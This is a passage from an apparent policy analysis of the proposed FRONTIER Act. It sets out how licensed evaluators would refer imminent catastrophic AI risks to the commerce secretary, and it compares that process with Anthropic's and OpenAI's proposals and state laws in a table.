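If the evaluator concluded that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft sets a similar deadline, but under this proposal the secretary could restrict the model without first asking a court.

The word "imminent" also matters less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to serious harm on about the scale in Anthropic's draft. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but the attack itself could be further off. A model on sale today might therefore pose an imminent risk if it could help someone make a virus over the coming year, although a court could read the words more narrowly.

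The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and the secretary would have to publish the order and its reasons, with any redactions. The developer could then challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

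The secretary could act without an evaluator's referral, or take no action after receiving one. The bill requires the secretary to give reasons for an order but not for ignoring a warning. An evaluator convinced about the virus might never learn why the government let the launch go ahead. Adding a sentence to the bill that requires the secretary to answer each referral in writing, with secret details in a classified annex, would fix this.

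The bill would make this procedure the only lawful way to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, as the government did in June, or any other power.

The proposal has a serious gap in coverage because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Anthropic warns in its framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If it does, a developer could train a dangerous model below the threshold without a licensed evaluator ever examining it.

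### One disagreement under five sets of rules

Only OpenAI's blueprint would require an outside evaluation before each major launch, and it would give the government no power to act on the result. Anthropic's two plans and the FRONTIER Act provide some way to stop a model, but the evaluator might not report until the model was already on sale.

| | What the evaluator concludes | What the developer must do if it disagrees | Who can stop the model |
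|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | At most, whether the developer complied with its safety duties | Follow its own framework and describe its risk assessments truthfully | Nobody, under California's law |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | How much risk remains, and which mitigations to add | Publish the findings and its response; if CAISI is late, it can launch without them | Nobody |
| **Anthropic's framework, with cabined discretion** | How high the risk is, and whether the developer's report is sound | Nothing, though it can challenge a remedy in court | An agency, or a court at its request, after a finding of significant risk or another listed violation |
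| **Anthropic's leaked draft** | Whether there is an imminent risk to report | Nothing, unless Commerce goes to court | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| **FRONTIER Act, very large developers** | Whether the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, and which repairs to make | Tell the evaluator within 14 days what it will do | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
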